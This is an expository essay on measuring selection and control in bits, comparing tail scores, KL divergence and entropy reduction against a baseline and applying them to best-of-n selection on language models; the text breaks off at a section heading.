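# Entropy reduction relative to a baseline as a common measure of selection and control

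## Selection, control and the quantities needed to measure them

Selection and control are two ways of getting a better result than an undirected process would give. Selection produces several candidates and keeps the best. Control steers a single process while it runs, usually by measuring its state and correcting it. Plant breeding and drug screening are mostly selection, while thermostats and autopilots are control. People who study selection tend to measure its strength by how improbable the result was, while those who study control tend to measure how much error or disorder it removed.

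Suppose one engineer draws 16 designs from a design program, tests them all and ships the best. Another has only one process, so she fits it with a sensor and corrects it as it runs, reducing its error to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Both results can be expressed in bits, which count halvings, but the two figures alone don't show which engineer did more. Selecting one design from 16 is 4 bits, because 16 is four doublings. That figure describes the odds of picking one particular design at random, not how good the design is by the program's usual standard. Reducing the error to a quarter is two halvings, or 2 bits, and that figure depends on what the process would have done without correction.

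In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and a co-author asked whether optimisation, the general term for what selection and control both do, could be measured on a common scale, as information is. They pointed out that "information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon measured it in bits, a scale that works across many settings. They did not find a measure of optimisation that satisfied them, mainly because they also wanted it to reflect how much better one outcome is than another.

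### Demski's distinction

The distinction between selection and control comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which responds in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky proposed scoring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. The score, in bits, is the number of times the set of all possible outcomes must be halved to get down to the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good and halving eight twice leaves two. Demski asked which space of possibilities the target is small relative to.

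His model case of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly builds and scores candidate solutions before it outputs one answer. Such a process can try any candidate and gets direct feedback on each. Looking at one candidate does not change how good the next one will be, and only the final output matters. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass.

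His model case of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers with sensors and fins. It flies only one path, so it cannot try a thousand and keep the one that hit. Each correction also changes which corrections it can make a second later. The target is still small, but only relative to paths the missile might have taken and did not.

This makes control difficult to measure. With selection, an observer can inspect the candidates and the scoring rule, and so can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. With a controller, the observer has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and Demski notes that it is "less clear how to define an un-optimized baseline". The goal may also be unclear, because a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

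Many systems mix selection and control. Demski considers several examples: a bottle cap, which holds water in but has no real sensors or actuators; a thermostat, which senses and corrects; a plant, which he treats as a very complex thermostat with no explicit target; a guided missile, which may carry a simple model of the world but probably doesn't search; and a chess program. The chess program is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it contains a selection process because it picks each move by searching through many possibilities. Selection processes can also contain controllers. Engineers often find good controllers by search, and a clever search algorithm has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, which is a small control problem.

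Demski says outright that he has no precise formal statement of the distinction. He tries several criteria and finds a counterexample to each:

- **Perfect feedback.** Selection might be the case where every candidate gets an exact score. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works from noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a thermostat.
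- **Independent choices.** Control might be the case where earlier choices alter later ones. But a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same options on every turn, and Demski still counts this as control, because the gambler has to live with the result of every pull.
- **Offline against online.** Selection might care only about the end result, and control about every step along the way. Demski likes this one best, but evolution by natural selection looks like an online process, and he is sure that it belongs with selection.

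### What the replies change

A reader objected to that last judgement in the comments under Demski's post, saying that natural selection has only one of Demski's four features, direct feedback on quality. Natural selection cannot try arbitrary organisms, since it can only modify the ones that exist. An organism's fitness depends on what evolution has already produced around it, and the process has no final output.

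In a more far-reaching reply in the same thread, the reviewer proposed replacing the contrast with one between systems that search internally and systems that merely behave, seen from outside, as though they were optimizing something. The reviewer took the second idea from Alex Flint, who defined an optimizing system as one that reliably moves towards a small set of target states. The reviewer also thought that every internal searcher would count as an optimizer from outside. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a system can search very well inside a wrong model of the world, and then it may optimize nothing outside itself.

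The internal-versus-outward division is more useful for most purposes because it separates questions about mechanism from questions about results. Demski comes close to it at the end of his post, where he suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. One of the researchers whose essay prompted the post agreed, and added that a purely behavioural test would be valuable because harm comes from behaviour, but that he and his co-authors had not managed to find one.

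The boundary between selection and control is still unclear. According to a later set of notes comparing rival frames for optimization, "selection vs control" names a bundle of correlated features but gives no criterion. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, instead distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions, such as a hacker looking for a way into a secure system, from behaviour shaped by a filter, such as bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. He put gradient descent in the second group, and readers soon asked whether it belonged there.

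Measurement doesn't require settling any of this. Bits of the kind defined below depend on what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and both can be determined without looking inside the machine. In a comment on David Manheim's *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), Demski similarly says that Yudkowsky's number still basically makes sense as a measure, even though the picture of optimization as random search that inspired it does not. The chess program does show that an observer has to specify which outcome to measure. One can measure how much the program's search improves a move by the program's own evaluation, or how much the program improves its results against real opponents, and the two measurements may give different numbers of bits.

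### The quantities, worked on a die

A roll of an ordinary die can illustrate all the terms. The *outcome* is the final state, text or event whose distribution is under study. Here it is the face that lands on top, and high faces are considered good. The *baseline*, q, is the distribution of outcomes in a stated counterfactual where nobody selects or controls anything. For a single roll without intervention, q gives each face a probability of 1/6. The *achieved distribution*, p, is the distribution of outcomes after someone intervenes.

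One player, the selector, rolls twice and keeps the higher result. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, 1 has a maximum of one, 3 have a maximum of two, and so on up to 11 with a maximum of six, so her p for results one to six is 1/36, 3/36, 5/36, 7/36, 9/36, 11/36. The other player, the controller, rolls once and turns the die upside down if it shows 1, 2 or 3. Since opposite faces add up to seven, it then shows 6, 5 or 4. His p gives each of 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/3.

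**Bits and nats.** An event of probability P carries log(1/P) units of information. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is to base 2 and the nat if it is natural. Shannon called the nat a natural unit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1957 reprint). Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, and any given face of a fair die carries log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, or 1.792 nats. One nat is 1.443 bits. Papers on machine learning often report nats without saying so, and a comparison that overlooks this is wrong by 44 per cent.

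**Entropy** is the average information in an outcome, H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), and measures how uncertain the outcome is beforehand. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The untouched die has 2.585 bits, the selector's die has 2.320 and the controller's has log₂ 3 = 1.585. *Entropy reduction* is the baseline's entropy minus the achieved entropy, H(q) − H(p). The selector removed 0.265 bits and the controller removed exactly 1.

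Whether entropy falls depends on which system is measured. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that will save or destroy the world and whose setting nobody knows. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy to rise by at least one bit elsewhere, for instance as waste heat. The total entropy of the universe does not fall, so there is a reduction only because someone chose to measure the switch.

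**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the achieved distribution has moved from the baseline: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero only when p equals q, and it is infinite if p allows an outcome that q rules out. For both dice players it equals the entropy reduction, 0.265 bits and 1 bit. That happens because the baseline is uniform, and with an uneven baseline the two quantities come apart, as a coin shows:

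| Baseline chance of heads | Achieved chance of heads | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 90% | 50% | −0.531 bits | 0.737 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 0 bits | 2.536 bits |

In the bottom row, a coin that nearly always landed tails now nearly always lands heads. Entropy reduction does not measure this change, because the coin is exactly as predictable as before. The upper two rows show that KL divergence is not symmetric, since going from a fair coin to a biased one gives a different number of bits from going back.

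**Mutual information**, I(X;C), is the average number of bits by which knowing C reduces the entropy of X. In a control problem, X is usually the state of the system and C the controller's action. For the dice controller, let X be the face he first sees and C his decision to turn the die or leave it. Knowing C cuts the possible faces from six to three, so I(X;C) = 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit. If the state is a fair coin and a sensor reads it correctly nine times in ten, the mutual information between the state and the reading is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

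Mutual information is also a KL divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of X and C with the one they would have if they were independent but each kept its usual frequencies. For the dice controller, the independent case is a player who turns the die half the time without looking. His die ends up as uniform as an untouched one, so he removes no entropy.

### One counterfactual under every measure

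Work on selection mostly uses either the *tail score* or the KL divergence from the distribution that supplied the candidates. The tail score, Yudkowsky's measure, is minus the log of the baseline probability of doing at least as well, so a 5 on a die scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Work on control mostly uses the drop in error or entropy compared with the uncontrolled system, and uses mutual information to describe what feedback contributes. Each of these measures compares what happened with a counterfactual baseline: a random draw, an unfiltered candidate, a system left alone, or an action taken blind. Yudkowsky explicitly describes his measure as how improbable an event would be "in the absence of optimization", relative to a prior. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by MacDermott and a co-author, also uses a default distribution, which may describe doing nothing or taking some default action.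 A commenter replied that finding the right default is basically the entire problem, since it already has to encode which results are easy to get in a given place, such as a taco in Berkeley but not in a desert.

The die example is just as sensitive to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is now to roll twice and keep the higher result, while the controller still rolls once and turns the low faces over. His entropy reduction falls from 1 bit to 0.735 bits and his KL divergence falls to 0.439 bits, so the two measures no longer agree.

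Comparing the engineers raises two questions. Can tail scores, KL divergences and entropy reductions be converted into one unit, so that a best-of-16 design and a corrected process can be measured on the same scale? If so, does the same engineer still come out ahead when the baseline changes?

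## Converting tail scores, KL divergence and entropy reduction into one another

Tail scores, KL divergences and entropy reductions are all measured in bits, but for the same intervention they can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A tail score equals a KL divergence when the intervention is a filter, and a KL divergence equals an entropy reduction when the baseline is uniform. Most baselines aren't uniform, but relabelling the outcomes can make them uniform. The tail score also needs a correction, because it is above zero even when there is no intervention.

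### Yudkowsky's tail score

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky finds the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by counting them or, if they form a continuum, by integrating over a measure (a rule that gives each region of outcomes a size). MacDermott and his co-author, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, use the default distribution q in both cases, so that the score of an outcome x is

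tail score of x = −log₂ q(outcomes at least as good as x).

Counting is then the special case in which q treats every outcome as equally likely. In an example from the comments there, a robot tidies a room that can be either tidy or untidy. Counting gives 1 bit, because the robot has hit one state out of two. But if the room would have been tidy with a probability of only 1 in 2,048 without the robot, the tidy room scores 11 bits.

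The score depends only on the order of the outcomes, so stretching the top end of the quality scale would not change it. If quality follows a bell curve under the baseline, an outcome one standard deviation above the mean scores 2.66 bits, because about 16 per cent of the baseline is at or above it.

A tail score can be computed from a single outcome, so a high score may be due to luck. In hypothesis testing, a P-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and minus its log is called the S-value or surprisal. The tail score is the S-value for the hypothesis that there was no optimizer. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, converts P-values into coin tosses. A P-value of 0.05 is 4.32 bits, roughly the surprise of four heads in a row, and 0.001 is 9.97 bits, or about ten heads. So a process with continuous outcomes and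 no optimizer will still score 4.32 bits or more one time in twenty.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected on related grounds. If any optimizer in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter wanted the ratio of the actual outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses. KL divergence is built from that ratio, but calculating it requires knowing p, which can't be determined from a single outcome.

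### Filters, where the tail score is a KL divergence

Suppose an inspector lets the baseline process run and accepts an outcome only if it belongs to some set E. Accepted outcomes keep their relative frequencies, so p(x) = q(x)/q(E) inside E and zero outside it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is therefore 1/q(E) for every outcome that can still occur, and the average of its log is the same constant:

D(p‖q) = −log q(E).

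The KL divergence depends only on the share of outcomes that pass, not on the shape of q. An inspector who accepts the best quarter of outcomes produces a divergence of 2 bits, whether or not quality follows a bell curve.

Yudkowsky's tail score for an outcome x is −log q(E), where E is the set of outcomes at least as good as x. This equals the KL divergence of a filter that accepts only outcomes in E. Keeping the best of several draws is a different operation with its own formula. For the robot, the tail score and the KL divergence are both 11 bits, because only one state counts as tidy and the room always ends up in it.

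The robot reduces entropy by only 0.006 bits, rather than 11. Without the robot, the room was almost certain to be untidy, so the baseline had only 0.006 bits of entropy to remove.

### Splitting KL divergence into two parts

To see where the other bits went, write out the definition of KL divergence and separate the logs:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p) + E_p(−log q).

Here E_p means the average over outcomes drawn from p. The term E_p(−log q) is the *cross-entropy*, the average surprise of someone who expects q while the outcomes actually come from p. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, gives the same relation as cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus entropy. Adding and subtracting H(q) gives

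D(p‖q) = [H(q) − H(p)] + [E_p(−log q) − H(q)].

The first bracket is the entropy reduction. The second, called the *shift*, is the average of −log q over the achieved outcomes minus its average over the baseline's own outcomes, which is H(q). The shift is positive when the intervention moves probability into outcomes that were unlikely under the baseline, and negative when it moves probability into outcomes that were already likely.

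For example, if a train runs late nine days in ten, then q = (0.9, 0.1) for late and on time. These are the same probabilities as for the earlier biased coin, so the entropy is again 0.469 bits. A late arrival has a surprise of 0.152 bits and a punctual one has 3.322 bits. The table gives values in bits for some possible results of reorganising the line. The average tail score assumes that passengers prefer punctual trains.

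| Achieved: late / on time | Entropy reduction | Shift | KL divergence | Average tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.332 |
| 50% / 50% | −0.531 | 1.268 | 0.737 | 1.661 |
| 10% / 90% | 0 | 2.536 | 2.536 | 2.990 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.469 | 2.853 | 3.322 | 3.322 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.469 | −0.317 | 0.152 | 0 |

When the train goes from usually late to usually on time, its entropy stays the same, as the coin's does, so all 2.54 bits of KL divergence are shift. When it goes from usually late to on time half the time, its entropy rises by 0.53 bits. Subtracting that rise from the shift of 1.27 bits gives a KL divergence of 0.74 bits.

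Entropy reduction works least well on the bottom two rows. A train that is always on time and one that is always late both give a reduction of 0.469 bits, because both are perfectly predictable. KL divergence distinguishes them, giving 3.322 bits for the punctual train and 0.152 bits for the late one, but only because lateness was common in the baseline. It doesn't measure what passengers want, so if trains had nearly always been punctual, making every train late would produce the larger KL divergence.

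Yu and Goyal (2023) defend negative values like the one in the second row. Their paper, *Principle of Information Increase*, compares two ways of measuring what an extra observation adds to someone's knowledge. One is the KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new. The other is the difference between two KL divergences, each measured from a common reference, and it amounts to an entropy reduction if that reference is uniform. They prefer the difference because it can be negative. An observer who has seen only white swans and then sees a black one ought to become less sure about the colour of swans, and they think a measure of knowledge gained should fall accordingly.

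That argument is reasonable for knowledge but applies poorly to steering, where the aim is to change what happens and predictability may not matter. The people running the railway would see a rise in punctuality from 10 to 50 per cent as an improvement, even though it made the trains harder to predict.

Neuroscientists have also had to choose between KL divergence and entropy reduction. According to *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory*, DeWeese and Meister used a KL divergence, called surprise, to stress that an observation had moved an estimate towards values that seemed very unlikely beforehand. The KL divergence includes this movement because it adds a shift term to the entropy reduction.

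### Why the two measures agree about sensors

Commenges gives an example in which entropy reduction and KL divergence differ sharply for one observation but agree on average. An engine catches fire on one flight in 1,000. Half of those flights crash, and no others do. Before a passenger knows anything about the engine, the chance of a crash is 0.0005 and the entropy is 0.0062 bits. If she sees flames, the entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit, so the entropy reduction is about −0.99 bits. The KL divergence from her old beliefs to her new ones is 4.48 bits.

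The averages over all flights include the 999 in 1,000 on which she sees a healthy engine and stops worrying. Her expected entropy after seeing the engine is 0.001 bits, so the average reduction is 0.0052 bits. The average KL divergence is also 0.0052 bits, and both equal the mutual information between the state of the engine and what happens to the plane.

When the passenger only observes, the average KL divergence equals the average entropy reduction. Looking at the engine doesn't change how often planes crash, so her possible new beliefs, weighted by how often she comes to hold each, average out to her old ones, and the shifts cancel. An intervention changes the frequencies themselves, as the railway's managers did, so the shift need not cancel. Anyone measuring control can therefore use either quantity for the average information a sensor provides, but must choose between them when measuring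 the controller's effect on the outcome.

### Uniform baselines, and how to get one

If q gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n, then −log q(x) is log n for every outcome. Its average is therefore log n under both p and q, so the shift is zero and KL divergence equals entropy reduction. That is why the two agreed for the players with the die. They agree for every possible p only if the baseline is uniform.

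The train's non-uniform baseline becomes uniform if lateness is divided by cause in the right proportions. Suppose there are nine causes of delay, each responsible for a late train one day in ten. With "on time", that makes ten equally likely outcomes and an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. Suppose the managers then raise punctuality to 90 per cent, as before, and the remaining delays are spread evenly over the nine causes. The achieved entropy is 0.786 bits, of which 0.469 bits come from whether the train is late and 0.1 × log₂ 9 = 0.317 bits from the cause. The entropy reduction is therefore 2.536 bits, compared with zero when there were only two outcomes.

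The KL divergence is 2.536 bits with or without the finer division, because every cause of delay has become nine times rarer. Entropy reduction does depend on how finely the observer divides the outcomes, and it equals KL divergence when the resulting outcomes are equally likely under the baseline.

Continuous outcomes can be divided by rank. We replace each outcome x with its baseline rank u, the share of the baseline that is at least as good as x. The best outcomes have ranks near 0, the median has rank 0.5 and the worst have ranks near 1. An outcome drawn from the baseline has a one-quarter chance of landing in the best quarter, and the same holds for any other fraction, so the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the original distribution.

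Social scientists use this method to compare groups. In *Relative Distribution* (2003), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Social Science Research Methods, Mark Handcock and Martina Morris place women's 1997 earnings in the distribution of men's, among people who worked full-time all year. If the two distributions matched, a tenth of the women would fall in each tenth of the men's distribution. In fact, 20 per cent fall in the bottom tenth, less than 5 per cent reach the top tenth, and about 75 per cent earn less than the median man. The last figure alone implies a KL divergence of at least 0.19 bits, the divergence of a 75/25 split from an even one. In *Beyond Mean and Deviance*, a review of Handcock and Morris's book on the method, Shalizi points out that departures from uniformity also show how the populations differ, which comparing means and variances mostly doesn't.

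The link to KL divergence takes a few lines. A thin slice of outcomes of width dx has baseline probability q(x)dx, so it takes up a length q(x)dx on the rank scale. The intervention gives the same slice a probability of p(x)dx. Dividing one by the other, the achieved density at that rank is

r(u) = p(x)/q(x).

For a continuous variable the entropy formula uses densities and an integral in place of probabilities and a sum, so the entropy of the achieved ranks is

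−∫ r(u) log r(u) du = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx = −D(p‖q).

The baseline's ranks have density 1 everywhere, so their entropy is zero. The entropy reduction on ranks is therefore 0 − (−D) = D, where D is the KL divergence. Iagar, Puertas-Centeno and Toranzo (2025), in *A new group of transformations related to the Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences*, study a wider family of relabellings with a parameter α, in which the new entropy is −αD. Baseline ranking is the case α = 1.

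### What stretching the scale does

As Yu and Goyal note, differential entropy, which is entropy computed on raw continuous outcomes, can be negative and changes with the coordinates. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and ½ has an entropy of −1 bit. Switching from millimetres to metres changes all such entropies by the same amount, so the difference between two of them stays the same. The difference can still change if the new scale is a nonlinear function of the old one.

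Suppose a machine's positioning error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 8 millimetres, and a correction narrows it to a uniform distribution between 0 and 2. The entropy falls from log₂ 8 to log₂ 2, a reduction of 2 bits. If we measure the squared error instead, its upper limit falls from 64 to 4 and its entropy falls from 5.557 bits to 1.557. The same correction now gives a reduction of 4 bits, twice as large.

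Error and squared error no longer disagree when outcomes are ranked against the baseline. An error of 2 millimetres and a squared error of 4 both fall at the boundary of the baseline's best quarter, so outcomes confined to that quarter score 2 bits on either measure. Counting halvings gives 2 bits for the engineer who cut her process's error to a quarter of what it would have been. If she had quoted mean squared error, as engineers often do, she would have reported a reduction to a sixteenth, and the same method would have given 4 bits for identical work.

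A KL divergence computed on quality ranks measures only the part of a change that affects quality. If an editor replaces one kind of good essay with another that is equally good, the KL divergence between the distributions of texts may be large even though the distribution of quality ranks does not change. Merging tied outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the KL divergence on ranks is at most the KL divergence on the full outcomes.

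Even when computed from quality ranks, entropy reduction doesn't show whether quality went up or down. Confining a process to the best quarter of its baseline gives 2 bits, and so does confining it to the worst quarter. The average tail score uses the same ranks but depends on direction. An outcome's tail score is −log₂ u, where u is the fraction of baseline outcomes at least as good, so the average is 3.44 bits for the best quarter and 0.20 bits for the worst.

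### What an untouched process scores

A natural requirement for any measure of optimization is that doing nothing should score nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for instance, defines an optimizer as a map from an initial distribution to a new one, and requires that zero optimizing power leave the distribution unchanged. KL divergence and entropy reduction are both zero in that case. The average tail score isn't. With continuous outcomes the ranks of an untouched process are uniform, so its average score in nats is

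∫₀¹ −ln u du = 1.

Without optimization, the tail score of a continuous outcome averages 1 nat, or 1.443 bits. *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (Greenland and Rafi, 2020) describes this nat as the expected "noise" in the score. The average is lower for discrete outcomes because tied outcomes count toward the tail probability. It is 0.5 bits for a fair coin and 1.003 bits for a fair six-sided die.

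The extra nat in the average tail score accumulates when scores are summed across tasks. Over ten independent tasks with continuous outcomes, an agent that does nothing scores an average total of 14.4 bits. Greenland and Rafi called S-values additive in early drafts of a companion article but later withdrew the word, because the combined evidence from several tests is less than the sum of the separate scores. KL divergences over independent tasks do add, so the same agent's total KL divergence from the baseline is zero.

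For a filter that accepts some best fraction of the baseline, subtracting 1 nat (1.443 bits) from the average tail score gives the KL divergence exactly. The outcomes that pass a best-quarter filter have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, so their average tail score is 2 + 1.443 = 3.443 bits, and the subtraction leaves 2 bits. The statistician I. J. Good made essentially this subtraction in the 1950s. Greenland and Rafi decline to follow him because scores below 1 nat then turn negative, which they consider a problem in a measure of evidence. Negative scores seem more tolerable in a measure of optimization, although any outcome outside the baseline's best 37 per cent would get one, including the median.

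Subtracting the baseline's average tail score is only a rough correction for processes other than filters. In the die example, the selector who rolled twice and kept the higher result averages a tail score of 1.484 bits, and the controller who turned low faces over averages 1.723 bits. Subtracting the untouched die's average of 1.003 bits leaves 0.481 and 0.720 bits. Their KL divergences were 0.265 and 1 bit. The controller's result is therefore about 1.5 times the selector's in corrected tail score, but nearly 4 times in KL divergence.

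What an average tail score does give, with continuous outcomes, is a minimum for the KL divergence. As Greenland notes, minus the natural log of a uniform P-value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the tail score of an untouched process does the same. Of all the distributions that raise this mean to S nats, the exponential with mean S is the closest to the baseline, and its KL divergence gives the bound

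D(p‖q) ≥ S − 1 − ln S (in nats).

An average tail score of 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 5.76 bits. A filter with the same average score would have a KL divergence of 8.56 bits.

The KL divergence has no corresponding maximum. If a controller holds a process at exactly the median quality of its baseline, every outcome scores 1 bit, which is less than the untouched process averages. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the baseline gives any exact value a probability of zero. With an instrument that can only distinguish thousandths of the rank scale, it would be 9.97 bits. The two measures differ because the controller has made the process extremely regular without making it good.

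### Properties of the measures

Every row below presupposes a baseline q that someone has already chosen.

| Measure | What else it needs | What it ignores | When it is infinite | When it is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail score of one outcome | An order of preference and the outcome | Luck; how much better one outcome is than another | The baseline never does as well | Never |
| Average tail score | An order of preference and p | How regular the results are, beyond their average score | p gives some probability to outcomes better than any in the baseline | Never; an untouched process averages up to 1 nat |
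| KL divergence | p | Which outcomes are better | p allows an outcome that q rules out, such as one exact value on a continuous scale | Never |
| Entropy reduction on raw outcomes | p and a way of dividing or scaling the outcomes | Which outcomes are better; whether they used to be rare | With finitely many outcomes, never; on a continuous scale, when p settles on one exact value | The achieved outcomes are less predictable than the baseline's |
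| Entropy reduction on baseline ranks | An order of preference and p | Whether quality rose or fell; differences between equally good outcomes | p settles on one exact rank | Never, because no distribution of ranks is more even than the baseline's |

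## Measuring best-of-n selection against its base policy

The engineer who ships the best of 16 designs has done 2.65, 4 or 4.88 bits of selection, depending on the measure. The 4-bit figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. The KL divergence (2.65 bits) and the average tail score (4.88 bits) compare the design she ships with what her design program usually produces.

Her method is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that produces outputs. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses to a prompt. The base policy is the baseline, q, and the policy that results from selection is the achieved distribution, p.

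### Deriving the KL divergence and the tail score

Suppose no two candidates ever tie. Describe each candidate by v, the share of the baseline that it beats, which is 1 minus its baseline rank u. For a single draw, v is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's v is below some value t only if all n candidates are below t, which has probability tⁿ. The winner's density is the derivative of that, n vⁿ⁻¹, while the baseline's density is 1 everywhere. So

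D(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ ln(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ ln v dv.

The last integral equals −1/n, which gives

D(p‖q) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same formula by comparing the largest of n exponentially distributed numbers with a single one. That route also leads to the tail score. As with any untouched process, each candidate's tail score in nats is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the winner's tail score is the largest of the n. Its average is the same as the time that n radioactive atoms, each with an average lifetime of 1, take to decay completely. With n atoms left, the next decay takes 1/n on average, then 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last atom takes 1. The expected tail score is

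1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats,

which is 3.381 nats, or 4.88 bits, for n = 16.

| n | KL divergence (bits) | log₂ n | Average tail score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 15.87 | 16.71 |

As n grows, the KL divergence approaches ln n − 1 nats and the tail score approaches ln n + 0.58 nats. The gap between them never exceeds 2.3 bits. It hardly matters at n = 60,000, but at n = 16 it is nearly as large as the KL divergence.

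The KL divergence is below 4 bits because best-of-16 is less strict than a filter that accepts only the top sixteenth of the baseline. That filter has a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits. All 16 draws fall outside the top sixteenth with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or 36 per cent, and best-of-16 still selects one of them.

### When selection raises entropy

Suppose the designs' scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most designs are mediocre and a few are very good. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is still 2.65 bits, because it depends only on ranks. But the entropy of the score rises by 0.79 bits, so the engineer's selection has an entropy reduction of −0.79 bits on raw scores. Entropy rises because the winner usually comes from the long upper tail, where scores are far apart. The winner's score has a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 1 for a random design.

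The two figures are consistent because, by the earlier identity, KL divergence is entropy reduction plus shift. The exponential density is e⁻ˢ, so the surprise of a score s is s nats. The average surprise is 1 nat for a random design and 3.381 nats for the best of 16, which makes the shift 2.381 nats. Entropy rises by 0.546 nats, so the entropy reduction is −0.546 nats and the KL divergence is 2.381 − 0.546 = 1.835 nats.

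Whether selection raises or lowers the entropy of the scores depends on the shape of their distribution. The same selection lowers it by about 0.91 bits if the scores follow a bell curve, whose upper tail is much thinner, and by the full 2.65 bits if they are uniform.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For n = 2 the formula gives 0.279 bits, but the KL divergence was only 0.265 bits for the player who rolled a die twice and kept the higher result. The two values differ because the die has only six faces. Many earlier papers on language models had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when outcomes are discrete it can overstate the KL divergence but never understate it.

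The proof orders the possible responses from worst to best on the scale from 0 to 1 and gives each an interval as wide as its base probability. If a response covers the interval from a to b, best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The continuous formula also counts the concentration of winning draws towards the upper end of each interval, even though every point in an interval represents the same response. It therefore overestimates the KL divergence between the best-of-n and base policies by exactly the KL divergence within the intervals.

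The overshoot is usually tiny for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared base probabilities. If no response has a probability above one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16. The overshoot becomes large when n is big enough for the best response to appear repeatedly among the candidates.

The paper's simplest example has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Selection can at most return the better outcome every time. That outcome has a surprise of 1 bit under the base policy, so the KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds 1 bit, however large n is.

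| n | Chance of the better outcome | True KL (bits) | Formula (bits) | Estimator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.189 | 0.279 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.663 | 0.918 | 0.720 |
| 16 | 99.998% | 0.9997 | 2.647 | 0.9998 |

The same ceiling applies to any test that an output either passes or fails. If a model's programs pass one time in a hundred, selecting for passes can produce at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, even with a million draws.

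The last column of the table is an estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose for cases where nobody can list all the responses. It needs only n and ε, the base policy's probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

This estimator treats the returned response as the best one possible, covering the top ε of the scale, and treats everything below it as a continuum. If ε is the probability of the best possible response, the estimate is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. If ε is instead the probability of the response actually returned, the estimator's average is conjectured to be an upper bound. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but the paper gives no proof.

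The estimator was tested on uniform distributions with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes. The true KL divergence levelled off once n reached roughly the number of outcomes, and the estimator followed it while the formula's value kept climbing. In one of the awkward cases also tested, the best of five outcomes had a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so the KL divergence stayed flat until n was large enough for that outcome to turn up among the draws. The estimator was close on average there, but a single estimate could be well off because it depends heavily on whether the draws include the rare outcome.

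The final experiment used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and a few hand-picked prompts. For "What is the capital of France?", which the model usually answers in one of a few ways, the simple formula was already too high at n of about 20. The estimator is therefore most useful for short factual answers. For an essay or a long program, the simple formula is good enough at moderate n.

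### Reinforcement learning on the same axis

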